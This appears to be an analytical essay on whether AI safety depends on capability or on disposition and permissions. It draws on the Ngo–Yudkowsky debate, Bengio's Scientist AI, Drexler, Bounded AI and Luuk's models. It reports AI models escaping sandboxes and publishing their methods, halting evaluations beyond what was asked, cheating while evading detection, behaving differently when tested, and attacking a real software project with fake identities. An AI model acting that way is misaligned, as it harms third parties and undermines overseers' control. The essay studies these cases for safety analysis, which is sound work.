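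Current models are weak evidence against Ngo's expectation. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found that Claude 4.6 showed so much awareness of being tested that the tests could not give reliable evidence of its alignment. But developers train such models on vast amounts of text about people, computers and AI, and then teach them to act as AI assistants, whereas Ngo had in mind a system trained on data more like the output of a particle collider.

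Ngo made the same argument about long-term memory, and Yudkowsky answered by citing Transformer-XL, whose attention span extended to about ten times what it saw in training. Yudkowsky still considered a limit on attention span a sensible precaution. He would raise it slowly, and no higher than the problem required. Ngo thought developers could get the limit automatically by training AI in settings where a long attention span brought no benefit. Yudkowsky warned that such a limit can fail if anything the system reads still carries traces of earlier events. For example, an assistant that forgets everything overnight can still carry information from one day to the next if it can leave itself notes in a file.

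A long memory also helps with some valuable work. According to Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, AI would have to reason over days to months and learn from sparse, late and noisy results to go from a hypothesis to an experiment and back to a better hypothesis. In mathematics, where checking is quick and takes few resources, a system can make progress by generating and scoring huge numbers of candidate solutions. Training for mathematics might therefore leave out the long memory that training for medicine would reward.

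Ngo's last argument was that reasoning about how to affect the world comes in degrees, ranging from solving physics equations that are barely distinguishable from pure mathematics to moving about in a physical body. Good science takes much less of this reasoning than running a company does, and Ngo thought the training data might determine how much of it a system acquires. Yudkowsky replied that the amount matters less than the underlying ability to do it. For someone in the sixteenth century, he argued, making one mRNA vaccine would be about as hard as making a hundred million, because even one requires nearly all the same knowledge.

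They did agree that a system with a shallow understanding of cause and effect would have memorised many patterns from its training data and would fail on an example slightly outside them. Yudkowsky doubted that such shallowness would be easy to find. He would have liked to say that a model might learn to multiply 27 by 18 without learning to find the area of a 27-by-18-metre rectangle, but Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, had shown that the two skills were close together.

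### Plans for imaginary situations

A few days later, Ngo tried a different way of separating intelligence from agency. Suppose a system receives a description of a situation and a goal, and writes a plan for reaching the goal from that situation. If nobody is in that situation, the system is not trying to achieve anything in the real world.

Yudkowsky accepted that such a system was possible in principle, and said it would be noticeably less dangerous, "though still dangerous". Training might not produce it, because a network that learns to plan for imaginary situations might also care about real ones. A plan that would kill its readers in the imaginary world might also harm them in the real one. If somebody described the real world to the system and called it hypothetical, the system would become a dangerous planner even though nothing inside it had changed.

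Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had drawn a similar line in a 2012 post, which Mateusz quotes in *Bounded AI might be viable*. Karnofsky's "tool" and "agent" both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity. The tool then shows the result to a person, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought this second step made the difference, whereas Yudkowsky thought the danger lay in any search strong enough to do the first step well.

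Yudkowsky also asked how the system would choose which plans to show people. Ngo guessed he was worried that a planner trained on people's feedback about its plans might learn to write plans that get good feedback instead of plans that are good. A planner that scores its plans by some other standard would not have the same incentive to deceive its readers, even if it could search just as well. So the way people train a planner affects how far they can trust its answers, even if Yudkowsky is right about the danger of strong search.

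### From GPT-3 to trained agents

Ngo's main evidence was GPT-3, which could reason a little without being very agentic. He said he would be "significantly less optimistic" if language models had to learn to perform tasks in complex environments through reinforcement learning (training by reward) before they could learn to reason. Yudkowsky suspected that enlarging GPT-3 would not by itself produce a true AGI, because of the same lack of agency that reassured Ngo.

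Developers have since moved much closer to the training that worried Ngo. They use reinforcement learning to reward language models for completing tasks, and the Singapore Consensus reports that releases of AI agents rose sharply during 2025 and that agents are becoming more autonomous. In September 2026, Yoshua Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described agents that had broken out of their containment to cheat on assigned tasks while trying to avoid detection. Some had coordinated towards goals nobody had given them, such as launching cyberattacks.

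This differs somewhat from the world Ngo described, since GPT-3 did learn some reasoning from text alone. But he can no longer point to the leading models as examples of intelligence without agency. His conditional claim that a system with a different training history would behave differently holds up better, since developers changed the training before these incidents happened. But they also made the models much more capable over the same years, so we cannot tell from the incidents how much of the change came from training. To find out, someone would have to compare models of similar capability that were trained in different ways.

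### Scientist AI

Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, wants to build the kind of system that Ngo imagined. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with collaborators, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. People could use the system for research or as a guardrail that checks AI agents' proposed actions. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea, with $40 million from philanthropic backers.

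A more exact version followed in July 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a system called the Predictor. Given some context x and a statement y, it estimates

P(y | x, D)

which is the probability that y is true, given x and a fixed body of data D. Three features are meant to keep it from becoming an agent.

The first is how it treats text. An ordinary language model learns to continue whatever people write, and may pick up their drives as well as their facts. The Predictor's data instead records most text as a claim made by a particular source on a particular date. If a company says its product is safe, the data records only that the company said so. *AI Safety* (2026) explains that whether the product is safe is a separate question, which the Predictor has to answer from all the evidence.

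Training must also not depend on what happens after the system gives an answer. A published election forecast can influence the vote, so a forecaster rewarded for every correct forecast might benefit from choosing self-fulfilling ones. The Predictor gets no such reward, because its training compares its answers only with a fixed set of data and starting assumptions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call this training "consequence-invariant" and the resulting system disinterested, because it has no stake in the effects of its answers.

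Finally, a guardrail compares the risk of answering with the risk of staying silent. Let p be the predicted probability of a specified harm if the system answers, and r the probability if it does not. The system withholds its answer when

ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(r / (1 − r)) > α

where α is a limit that people set in advance. If answering would raise the chance of harm from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, the left-hand side is about 2.3, so a limit of 1 would block the answer. The same check could apply to an agent that wants to install a software patch. The Predictor would estimate the likely consequences, and ordinary code would permit the installation only if the risk was low enough.

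Bengio, Richardson and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause a disaster despite the guardrail, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. If it needed twenty such errors, and each had an independent one-in-ten chance of arising, the chance of all twenty would be one in a hundred billion billion. Real errors can share a cause, which makes them more likely to occur together, so the proof also assumes that training does not steer towards the harmful combinations. Consequence-invariant training is supposed to make that assumption plausible.

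If the Scientist AI design works, it is a direct counterexample to the view that capability alone determines safety. Bengio expects a Scientist AI to become both more accurate and safer with more computing power, whereas he thinks AI agents become harder to trust. A Predictor and an agent could then have the same knowledge but differ greatly in how safe they are to query.

The proof does not cover honest mistakes, hazards that the data gives no reason to expect, or people who use an honest Predictor to do harm. There is also no finished method yet for turning ordinary text into records of who claimed what. In November 2026, Be Giant described the system as one that researchers in Montreal were still building, so the case for it rests more on mathematics than on experiments.

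Bengio also accepts that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal, following its answer, reporting the result and asking again. One reader of the 2025 proposal thought it drew far too sharp a distinction between a Scientist AI and an agent, because a program that only grades chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays its top-graded move. The same reader pointed out that several theories might fit all the data yet give different answers to questions that nobody can check, so a very intelligent system could choose among them without anyone noticing.

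Another reader replied that training can still make dangerous agents more or less likely. At one extreme, a system would be trained for years to raise a company's share price, taking many actions every second. Today's reinforcement learning for language models is much milder, since the tasks are shorter and less closely connected to the outside world. At the other extreme, a system would be trained on direct evaluations of each output, regardless of the output's effects. On this view, the Predictor can be safer than an agent without being wholly different from one.

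Like Yudkowsky's point about describing the real world to a hypothetical planner, the chess example shows that adding agency takes little work. It does not show that asking the program to grade a move is dangerous, because someone still has to play the moves.

### Separate AI services

Bengio would keep a powerful general system and remove its goals. Another option is to use many separate AI services instead of a single powerful system. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that such services could together do everything people want from a general AI agent. Each would perform a bounded task, and some would develop new services.

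Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system receives a text, returns a translation and is finished. It might translate better if it knew a lot about psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, but training for quality and efficiency would direct all that knowledge towards translating. Drexler thinks even superintelligent knowledge of the world need not lead to strategic behaviour. His approach limits what the system works on rather than what it knows, which is what MIRI's imagined medical project limits.

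Drexler also thought that developers could get advice from a very capable system without training it to manipulate people, by scoring each plan on what would happen if the client followed it. Suppose plan A would be worth 80 points if followed and plan B 60, but the client has a 50% chance of accepting A and a 90% chance of accepting B. A system scored on what happens after it gives its advice would average 40 points for recommending A and 54 for B, so it would recommend the worse plan. It would also score higher by using any trick that makes clients more likely to agree. Under Drexler's method, the system would recommend A, and being persuasive would not raise its score. He admitted that competition might still favour systems whose messages appeal to people for bad reasons.

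An AI translator that knew psychology and engineering well would have much of the knowledge it needed to manipulate people or design weapons. Drexler argues that it would have no reason to use the knowledge that way during a short task with a clear end. Yudkowsky's argument about red and blue cars implies that the translator would still have the ability, which someone could direct at another task. Both can be right, in which case the translator is safe to query for translations but unsafe to leave where others could retrain it.

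Drexler offered his model partly as a prediction of where AI was heading, and that prediction has held up poorly. Leading developers now build general models and train them to act as agents. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, give part of the reason. A purpose-built tool needs good labelled data and specialist engineers, whereas a general model can take on a new task with just a new prompt. Many agents split their work among smaller "subagents", which slightly resembles Drexler's model, but when every subagent is a copy of the same general model, none has a limited set of abilities.

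The scheme still has some value as a design, though Drexler never claimed it was free of risk. He warned that AI services could help bad actors and make it easier to build the dangerous agents he hoped to avoid. He also thought researchers needed to study when a collection of services might start to behave like an agent.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Drexler's services have limited tasks, and Bengio's Predictor has no goals. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) offers a scheme that accommodates both. He defines AGI by its autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He wants governments to prevent the development of systems that combine all three at or above the highest human level, partly by capping developers' computing power.

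In *Engineering the future*, the essay's chapter on what people should build instead, Aguirre treats systems with only one of the properties as the least troubling. An auction bot acts by itself but only bids, and AlphaGo is brilliant at Go but does nothing else. Systems with two properties are more useful but riskier. Aguirre calls the permitted systems "Tool AI" and stresses that being a tool does not make something safe. A chainsaw is still dangerous, though in a different way from a pet tiger.

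The Singapore Consensus, produced with the help of more than a hundred contributors from thirteen countries, uses this scheme. AlphaFold, the protein-structure predictor, has high intelligence in one field but little autonomy or generality. A robotic lawn mower has only autonomy. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would have autonomy and intelligence, but the risk of people losing control of it would be negligible because it would lack generality.

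Developers can make a system safer by limiting each of these properties. They can restrict what an agent is able to affect, which is called sandboxing. The consensus cites an agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025. Developers can also reduce generality by trying to remove knowledge of dangerous fields, and they can use a less intelligent system for tasks that don't need a better one, such as writing a summary or answering a simple factual question. The consensus cautions that methods for avoiding hazardous abilities are not always reliable or competitive in practical use.

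The scheme shows why a single capability level is a poor guide to safety. Generality is the breadth of a system's capability profile and intelligence is its height, but autonomy depends on agency and permissions, which can differ between two systems with identical profiles. However, the scheme works better for loss of control than for misuse. Aguirre notes that a malicious person who wants chemical weapons must now find and pay a team of willing chemists, and that a powerful tool could replace the team. The tool would need no autonomy, since its user would supply that.

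It can also be hard to say when a system becomes general. In his post *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, Steve hoped to avoid such problems with a simple rule that AGIs may do nothing except display output on a screen, though he later said the post did not reflect his current thinking. He would still have allowed agents with narrow abilities but was not sure where to draw the line. A commenter replied that an organisation that had profited from years of upgrades would insist that its system was still narrow after the next one.

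Combining systems raises a similar difficulty. Aguirre suggests building powerful systems out of limited parts that people can monitor, so that only the whole is both general and highly capable. The safety of the parts then proves little about the safety of the whole. If someone lets the whole act without supervision, it is autonomous, general and highly capable, even though no single part is all three. Aguirre therefore asks that any system acting autonomously come with a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it.

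### Bounded AI

Mateusz, writing in early 2025 for the research group Convergence Analysis, tried to describe the systems that such schemes should aim for. He imagines a space with one dimension for each ability and treats each capability profile as a point in it. Some profiles would deliver much of what people hope to get from superintelligence. Others combine abilities in ways that could cause a catastrophe. There may be a region between the two, which he calls the Goldilocks Zone, where a system is useful but not catastrophically dangerous, and *Bounded AI* would stay inside it.

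A simplified example shows why the zone of useful and safe systems might or might not exist. Suppose a system's skills in chemistry and persuasion are each scored from 0 to 10. The system is useful if it scores at least 7 in chemistry, and dangerous if it also scores at least 5 in persuasion. A system with 9 in chemistry and 3 in persuasion is then useful and safe, while one with 7 in chemistry and 5 in persuasion is dangerous, although both total 12 points. But if the skills are so closely linked that persuasion is never more than 2 points below chemistry, any system that scores at least 7 in chemistry also scores at least 5 in persuasion, so no system is both useful and safe.

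Whether the zone exists depends on how closely the useful and dangerous skills are linked, which Ngo and Yudkowsky could not settle. Mateusz calls its existence a conjecture. His evidence was that models at the time had very uneven abilities. OpenAI's o1, for example, could answer doctorate-level questions but could not play noughts and crosses perfectly. Those models are now old, and Mateusz did not know how long such gaps would last. AlphaFold is a better example, because developers built it for one purpose and it has been highly useful in biology.

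Since nobody can be sure where a system lies in this space, Mateusz also wants people to be able to stop it before it does unacceptable damage. He asks how large its effects could be and how easily people could interrupt them, both inside and outside its field of work. The larger or less certain the possible effects, the surer people need to be that they can step in.

Narrow systems are easier to test. Their developers define the task in advance and have examples of correct answers, so they can measure how often the system is wrong. Relins and Birks, who study AI in policing, observe that general models have no equally settled standard of success. They also warn that a tool can look narrow when it is a general model with a specialised interface. A drug-research program of that kind would not be a Bounded AI, because it would still have the abilities its designers wanted to leave out. Even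 a truly narrow tool may be unsafe, as face recognition and crime prediction have shown.

### A drug-research assistant

Mateusz works through the example of a laboratory assistant that looks for new drugs. It searches scientific papers and the internet, chooses where to start a computer search for promising molecules, and tests the results on cells or on organoids, which are tiny laboratory-grown versions of organs.

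To do this, the assistant must understand the literature, use online research tools and use what it learns to search through possible chemicals. It must also design experiments and correct faults while the experiments are running. Mateusz would forbid it a good understanding of human psychology and social life, which it could use to persuade people, and the computer engineering it would need to copy itself to other machines.

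He adds several safeguards. A trustworthy person, or an automated system that does not use AI, would check every experiment before it went ahead. The search would favour molecules similar to drugs already tested. Promising molecules would then go through full animal and human trials, with careful attention to harms that might appear only after many years.

Mateusz mentions one proposal, without necessarily taking it seriously, that would add a language barrier. Developers would translate a large body of scientific work into Sumerian and train the research AI only on that. A second, less intelligent AI would translate its answers into English, but only if they concerned medicine. To manipulate its operators, the research AI would first have to trick the translator. If it escaped, it would have trouble communicating with anyone, and people would soon notice that it was using Sumerian.

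### Where the two lists overlap

Mateusz includes medical research among his "high-risk" fields, where the abilities that bring great benefits are hard to separate from those that could cause unacceptable damage. The drug-research assistant may therefore be a less favourable case than it looks, even though chemistry seems to have little to do with persuasion.

An assistant that searches the internet will find a lot of material about people and computers, even if its developers kept such material out of its training. Some medical questions also require psychology. Research into antidepressants, for example, has to consider how patients describe their moods and how they respond to a placebo. Zitnik thinks useful biomedical AI must pursue one line of research for months, which would require the long memory that Ngo hoped training could leave out. As a partial remedy, Zitnik suggests that scientists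 choose the experiments while the AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it.

Chemistry itself causes the most trouble because, as in Yudkowsky's example of the anaesthetic, knowledge of drugs is also knowledge of poisons. Mateusz's list of forbidden abilities, which does not mention this problem, would make it harder for the assistant to escape or manipulate anyone but would do little to stop a user from asking for a poison. Forbidding chemistry would make the assistant useless, so developers would have to rely on checking requests and experiments.

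Mateusz's other examples show how much the overlap varies from one field to another:

| System | What it must be able to do | What it must not be able to do | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-research assistant | Read papers, search for molecules, run experiments | Understand people well, copy itself to other computers | Partial, and larger once misuse counts |
| Computer assistant | Handle everyday work on a user's computer | Get around its own security measures | Large, since both need skill with computers |
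| Software engineer | Write and test programs | Add back doors, copy itself elsewhere, improve itself | Almost complete |
| Surgical planner | Plan an operation within set limits | Understand its simulation well enough to cheat it | Uncertain, since it must use the simulation to plan |

The proposal comes close to contradicting itself in the case of the software engineer, because a programmer who can recognise and remove a back door knows enough to write one. Mateusz's safeguards for this case include forbidding the system to improve itself and requiring mathematical guarantees or very extensive tests of its code. These measures control what the system does with its skill, and would be just as useful for a system with no limits on its abilities.

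Mateusz also excludes work in any field that developers don't understand well enough to predict what might go wrong, because they can't set limits for it. He thinks nobody yet understands AI alignment that well. A bounded system might help with parts of alignment research that people can check, but it could not take over the research as a whole, which in 2021 was the task Ngo most wanted to give to an AI.

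## The case that disposition and permissions matter

In programming, the useful and dangerous skills overlap almost completely, so developers cannot make an AI programmer safe by leaving out the dangerous ones. They can still influence its disposition, meaning whether it tends to misuse its skills, and set its permissions, meaning which computers and accounts it can reach. Some researchers think these matter at least as much as capability, because they determine how much harm a system actually does within the limits of its capability.

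Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an AI system's effects depend on what its operators permit, who uses it and what safeguards surround it, as well as its capability. They reject the simple rule that more capable AI means greater danger. Their view is compatible with the inability argument, since a system too weak to cause a catastrophe will not cause one whatever it is permitted to do, but it conflicts with the claim that every system above some level of capability is too dangerous to query.

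### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of customers. In the system card, a report on the model's abilities and behaviour, Anthropic called it the best-aligned model the company had released "by a significant margin". Anthropic also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

Anthropic explained this with an analogy. A careful, experienced mountain guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice would, because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs and those guides can take them to more dangerous places.

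When a more capable model does act badly, it can do more damage. It also tends to use complex tools in ways that an ordinary user finds hard to follow, so people supervising it casually catch fewer problems. Because it is reliable, people are tempted to give it more access and check on it less often. Anthropic, for example, often let Mythos Preview use more tools and data than earlier models, with less human involvement.

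The company's tests supported its claim about disposition. Mythos Preview was less than half as likely as an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to cooperate with misuse in adversarial tests, and deceptive behaviour also fell by more than half. But its failures could be dramatic. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It gained broad internet access and emailed the researcher. It then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

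On another occasion, a researcher asked an early version of the model to stop one evaluation, and it stopped every similar evaluation that anyone in the company was running. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all involving early versions. Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to complete its tasks by unwanted means and was not pursuing a hidden goal.

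Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the overall risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company based this rating on how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security. These are the first two factors in the formula for expected harm.

### Rarer attempts, greater harm

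An example with invented numbers shows how a better-behaved model can do more harm. The last column describes the newer model after its operator restricts the accounts it can use.

| | Older model | Newer model | Newer model, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful attempts | 1 in 10,000 tasks | 1 in 20,000 tasks | 1 in 20,000 tasks |
| Chance of success | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Damage if it succeeds | $10,000 | $50,000 | $5,000 |
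| Expected harm per task | $0.20 | $1.50 | $0.15 |

The newer model makes half as many harmful attempts per task, but its expected harm per task is seven and a half times as great. If people also give it four times as many tasks, its total expected harm is thirty times as great. To match the older model's expected harm per task, it would have to make only one harmful attempt in 150,000 tasks, one-fifteenth of the older model's rate.

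Restricting the newer model's accounts brings its expected harm below the older model's, without changing its abilities or its disposition. So greater capability need not mean greater harm. But people often want a more capable model because they can give it more access. Someone who thinks capability determines safety can therefore argue that greater capability leads people to grant more permissions, and that few customers would choose the product described in the restricted column.

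That prediction may well be right, but it concerns choices that people can change. Anthropic urged its customers not to use Mythos Preview where a reckless action could cause hard-to-reverse damage. A customer who follows this advice gives up some of the model's usefulness in return for safety.

### Similar abilities, different conduct

Mythos Preview differed from earlier models in its capability, disposition and permissions, so its history cannot show how much each one contributed. A comparison of several models under the same conditions is more informative. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios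 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

Mythos 5.2 crossed the boundary less than a twelfth as often as Mythos 5, and lower capability does not explain the difference. In Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests, the intermediate version, Mythos 5.1, did at least as well as Mythos 5. METR (2026) then judged Mythos 5.2 substantially more capable than Fable 5.1, the version of Mythos 5.1 with added safeguards, on tasks whose results people can verify. If capability alone determined conduct, Mythos 5.2 should have crossed the boundary at least as often as Mythos 5.

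The result is strong evidence that disposition can improve while capability grows. However, Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use. The 3.1% rate is also not negligible, since at that rate an agent that met a thousand weak barriers would bypass about 31 of them.

### An attack on a real software project

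When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it described the model's level of misaligned behaviour in tests as low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity task with internet access and its safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model targeted a real software project on GitHub, a code-sharing website. It submitted malicious code, created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted, but Anthropic called the model's conduct severe.

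*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that in later replays of the scenario, Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Yet when researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often said that attacking would be harmful. It could recognise the harm, so it failed because of its disposition rather than a lack of ability. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, though they also said more often that they were being tested.

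Permissions mattered too, because the same model with the same disposition could not have submitted anything to a real project without an internet connection. The incident required the ability to write the malicious code, a tendency to use it and a way to deliver it.

The incident is also a reason not to rely on disposition, because pre-release tests had not revealed how the model would behave. By the time Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it had raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from very low to low, saying that incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

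Something similar had happened with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic tested for 24 hours before letting its staff use the model as an agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored everyday use. Rare failures are easy to miss in a short test. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 sessions, there is about a 90% chance that it won't happen in a test of 1,000 independent sessions.

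### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as "two configurations" of one new model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes their successors the same way. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos.

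Mythos and Fable have the same underlying model, but someone who wants help with a cyberattack is more likely to get it from Mythos. This comparison is about as close as real products come to a test of the claim that equally capable systems are equally safe. For misuse, the claim is false unless we count safeguards as part of a system's capability, which would make the claim true by definition.

Safeguards may stop harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, although Anthropic considered its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. If Anthropic is right, many of the requests the older safeguards stopped were probably harmless.

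The safeguards also do much less to prevent harm that the model causes on its own. Anthropic expected Fable 5 to be about as well aligned as Mythos 5 because they share an underlying model. A filter that stops questions about pathogens will not make an agent more careful with its user's files. Filters also protect people only while outsiders have to go through them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* raises the possibility that unauthorised users could gain access to Mythos. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any outside filter.

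Under the European Commission's 2025 code of practice, differences in disposition or safeguards can prevent a provider from using the exemption for models that are "similarly safe" to an accepted one, even if the new model's benchmark scores are no higher. Suppose a provider had released a model that behaved like Mythos 5.2 and then wanted to release one that behaved like Mythos 5. The second model would be no more capable, but the provider would know that it crossed sandbox boundaries far more often. If that materially raised the risk, the provider could not use the exemption. A provider also could not rely on an assessment of Fable to release Mythos if removing the safeguards materially raised the risk. The code still gives capability a special role, since more than a minor gain on the relevant benchmarks is enough to rule out the exemption.

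### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, put permissions ahead of capability and disposition. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI is a "normal technology" that people can keep under control as they have other powerful tools. They think debates about superintelligence confuse capability with power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. Human biology has barely changed, but knowledge and technology have given people the power to alter the climate, which their distant ancestors lacked.

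On this account, rising capability leads to a loss of control only if a capable system first gains a great deal of power and then uses it against people's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people who worry about superintelligence see little hope of keeping such a system from gaining power, so they concentrate on aligning its aims with human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect capability to keep rising and doubt that alignment will do much to prevent harm, so they want to stop capable systems from gaining power.

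Many of the methods Narayanan and Kapoor recommend come from older branches of engineering. One is the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. An assistant that schedules meetings, for instance, needs to see a calendar but not a bank account. Designers can also add circuit breakers, which halt a system automatically when a measurement crosses a limit, and make its actions reversible where possible. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action, because they expect that the reviewer would soon approve everything without thinking, or that a less careful competitor would win.

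Their confidence depends on a prediction that AI will not become much more capable than people who use AI. They doubt, for example, that it will greatly outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are wrong about persuasion, a system might persuade people to let it past restrictions that it could not break.

They also expect businesses to limit how much control they give AI, because poorly controlled systems make too many errors to be profitable. Mythos Preview suggests a weakness in this argument. It made few serious errors, so Anthropic trusted it with more, and the errors it did make became more damaging. When failures are rare but severe, people may not be discouraged from handing over control until after the damage is done.

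### Intelligence, knowledge and control

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, tries to rank the factors more formally in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). He puts control first, knowledge second and intelligence last. He defines control as the actions a system can carry out with its current permissions, tools and physical access, and knowledge as what it can look up without running experiments or breaking into anything. Intelligence is how efficiently it picks out ideas that turn out to be right, compared with another system that has the same knowledge and computing power.

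Luuk scores intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C) from 0 to 1 and describes a system's competence, or real-world impact, as

IKC + KC + C

Each term stands for a different route to impact. IKC covers new discoveries, which require intelligence, knowledge and the means to act on them. KC covers known procedures, such as recipes, which take little intelligence to follow. C covers control alone, as in Luuk's example of a leader of ordinary ability who inherits an autocratic state and does enormous harm with it.

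Suppose a system has an intelligence of 1, a knowledge of 0.5 and a control of 0.1. Under Luuk's formula, its competence is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.1, or 0.2. Halving its intelligence reduces the total only to 0.175, whereas halving its control reduces it to 0.1. This difference arises because Luuk put control in every term and intelligence in only one, so it reflects his ranking and is not evidence for it. He says he does not intend the formula as a calibrated law.

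He also calculates how much faster intelligence can make a search for useful discoveries. Let β be a system's intelligence and r the share of available ideas that are productive. With probability β, the system chooses the best idea, and otherwise it chooses at random. Its chance of choosing a productive idea is therefore

β + (1 − β)r

If a tenth of the ideas are productive, a system with an intelligence of 0.9 has a chance of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.91, of finding a productive one on each try. A system with an intelligence of 0.1 has a chance of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.19. The more intelligent system therefore finds productive ideas about 4.8 times as fast. This ratio approaches 0.9/0.1, or 9, as productive ideas become rarer, and falls to 1 if every idea is productive.

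The bound assumes that how long a test takes doesn't depend on who chooses it. A better chemist may need fewer experiments, but cells in a dish grow at the same rate for any chemist.

Luuk then ran six sets of simulations. In each, an agent works through a hundred possible discoveries, some of which it can test only after making others. All but one also mix in useless ideas. Some make the agent wait for approval before it can test ten of the most important ideas. The table gives the average time each agent took to make every gain it could. One unit is the length of a digital test, and a physical test takes 100 units.

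| Simulation | Intelligence 0.1 | Intelligence 0.9 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge already available, no useless ideas added | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 times |
| Most knowledge already available, many useless ideas | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 times |
| Digital work, little starting knowledge | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital work with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical work, little starting knowledge | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
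| Physical work with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

Intelligence helped least when most of the knowledge was available and there were few bad ideas to avoid. Physical experiments greatly slowed every agent. Requiring approvals made the highly intelligent agent take nearly five times as long to do digital work, but the ordinary agent only 1.6 times as long. Luuk concludes that approvals are especially effective against highly intelligent systems, because they waste so little time on bad ideas that they spend most of their time waiting.

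In the same simulations, however, lowering a system's intelligence from 0.9 to 0.1 delayed it more than adding approvals did. Even with approvals, the highly intelligent agent finished its digital work in 51.5 units, well ahead of the ordinary agent without them. The gap was wider in physical work.

Luuk acknowledges that lowering intelligence causes substantial delays in every simulation. But he argues that if a system were improving itself very quickly, nobody could reduce its intelligence in time, so people would need restrictions in place already. If it were improving slowly enough for people to reduce its intelligence, they would also have time to restrict its control and knowledge. Limiting intelligence would also make the system less useful, and would not prevent the harm it could do with known procedures or control alone. This is a reasonable practical case for restricting control,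 but it does not depend on the simulations.

Luuk's evidence on knowledge is harder to interpret. The agents that started with little knowledge finished digital work slightly sooner than the second simulation's agents, which started with most of the knowledge they needed, but the two simulations also differed in other settings, including the number of useless ideas. When he changed only the starting knowledge, agents with less of it took longer, though they also ended up with different levels of ability.

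Luuk presents the simulations as an illustration, not a model of deployed AI. They hold the length of a test fixed, although an intelligent system might invent an instrument that made later tests faster. They also leave out competition between developers and knowledge gained by reasoning alone. Luuk considers his argument weakest for purely digital work, where a system can run tests at computer speed and may act before anyone can respond. He also sets alignment aside and asks what happens if a system misuses its abilities, so his ranking does not measure how much disposition matters.

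### Novices in a laboratory

Biology provides direct evidence that physical work limits what knowledgeable AI can do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

A model can explain how to grow cells, but the novice still has to keep them free of contamination and notice when something has gone wrong. If the novice fails at one essential stage, excellent answers about the other stages help little. The trial therefore supports the view that a query's danger depends on what the user can do with the answer.

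The trial supports that view only for the people and models it tested. A study of this size can miss a modest benefit, and models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. A trained biologist who lacked only one piece of information might gain far more from a single answer than a novice would. An AI with access to an automated laboratory would not need a novice to do the lab work, which is another reason permissions matter.

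### Systems that widen their own permissions

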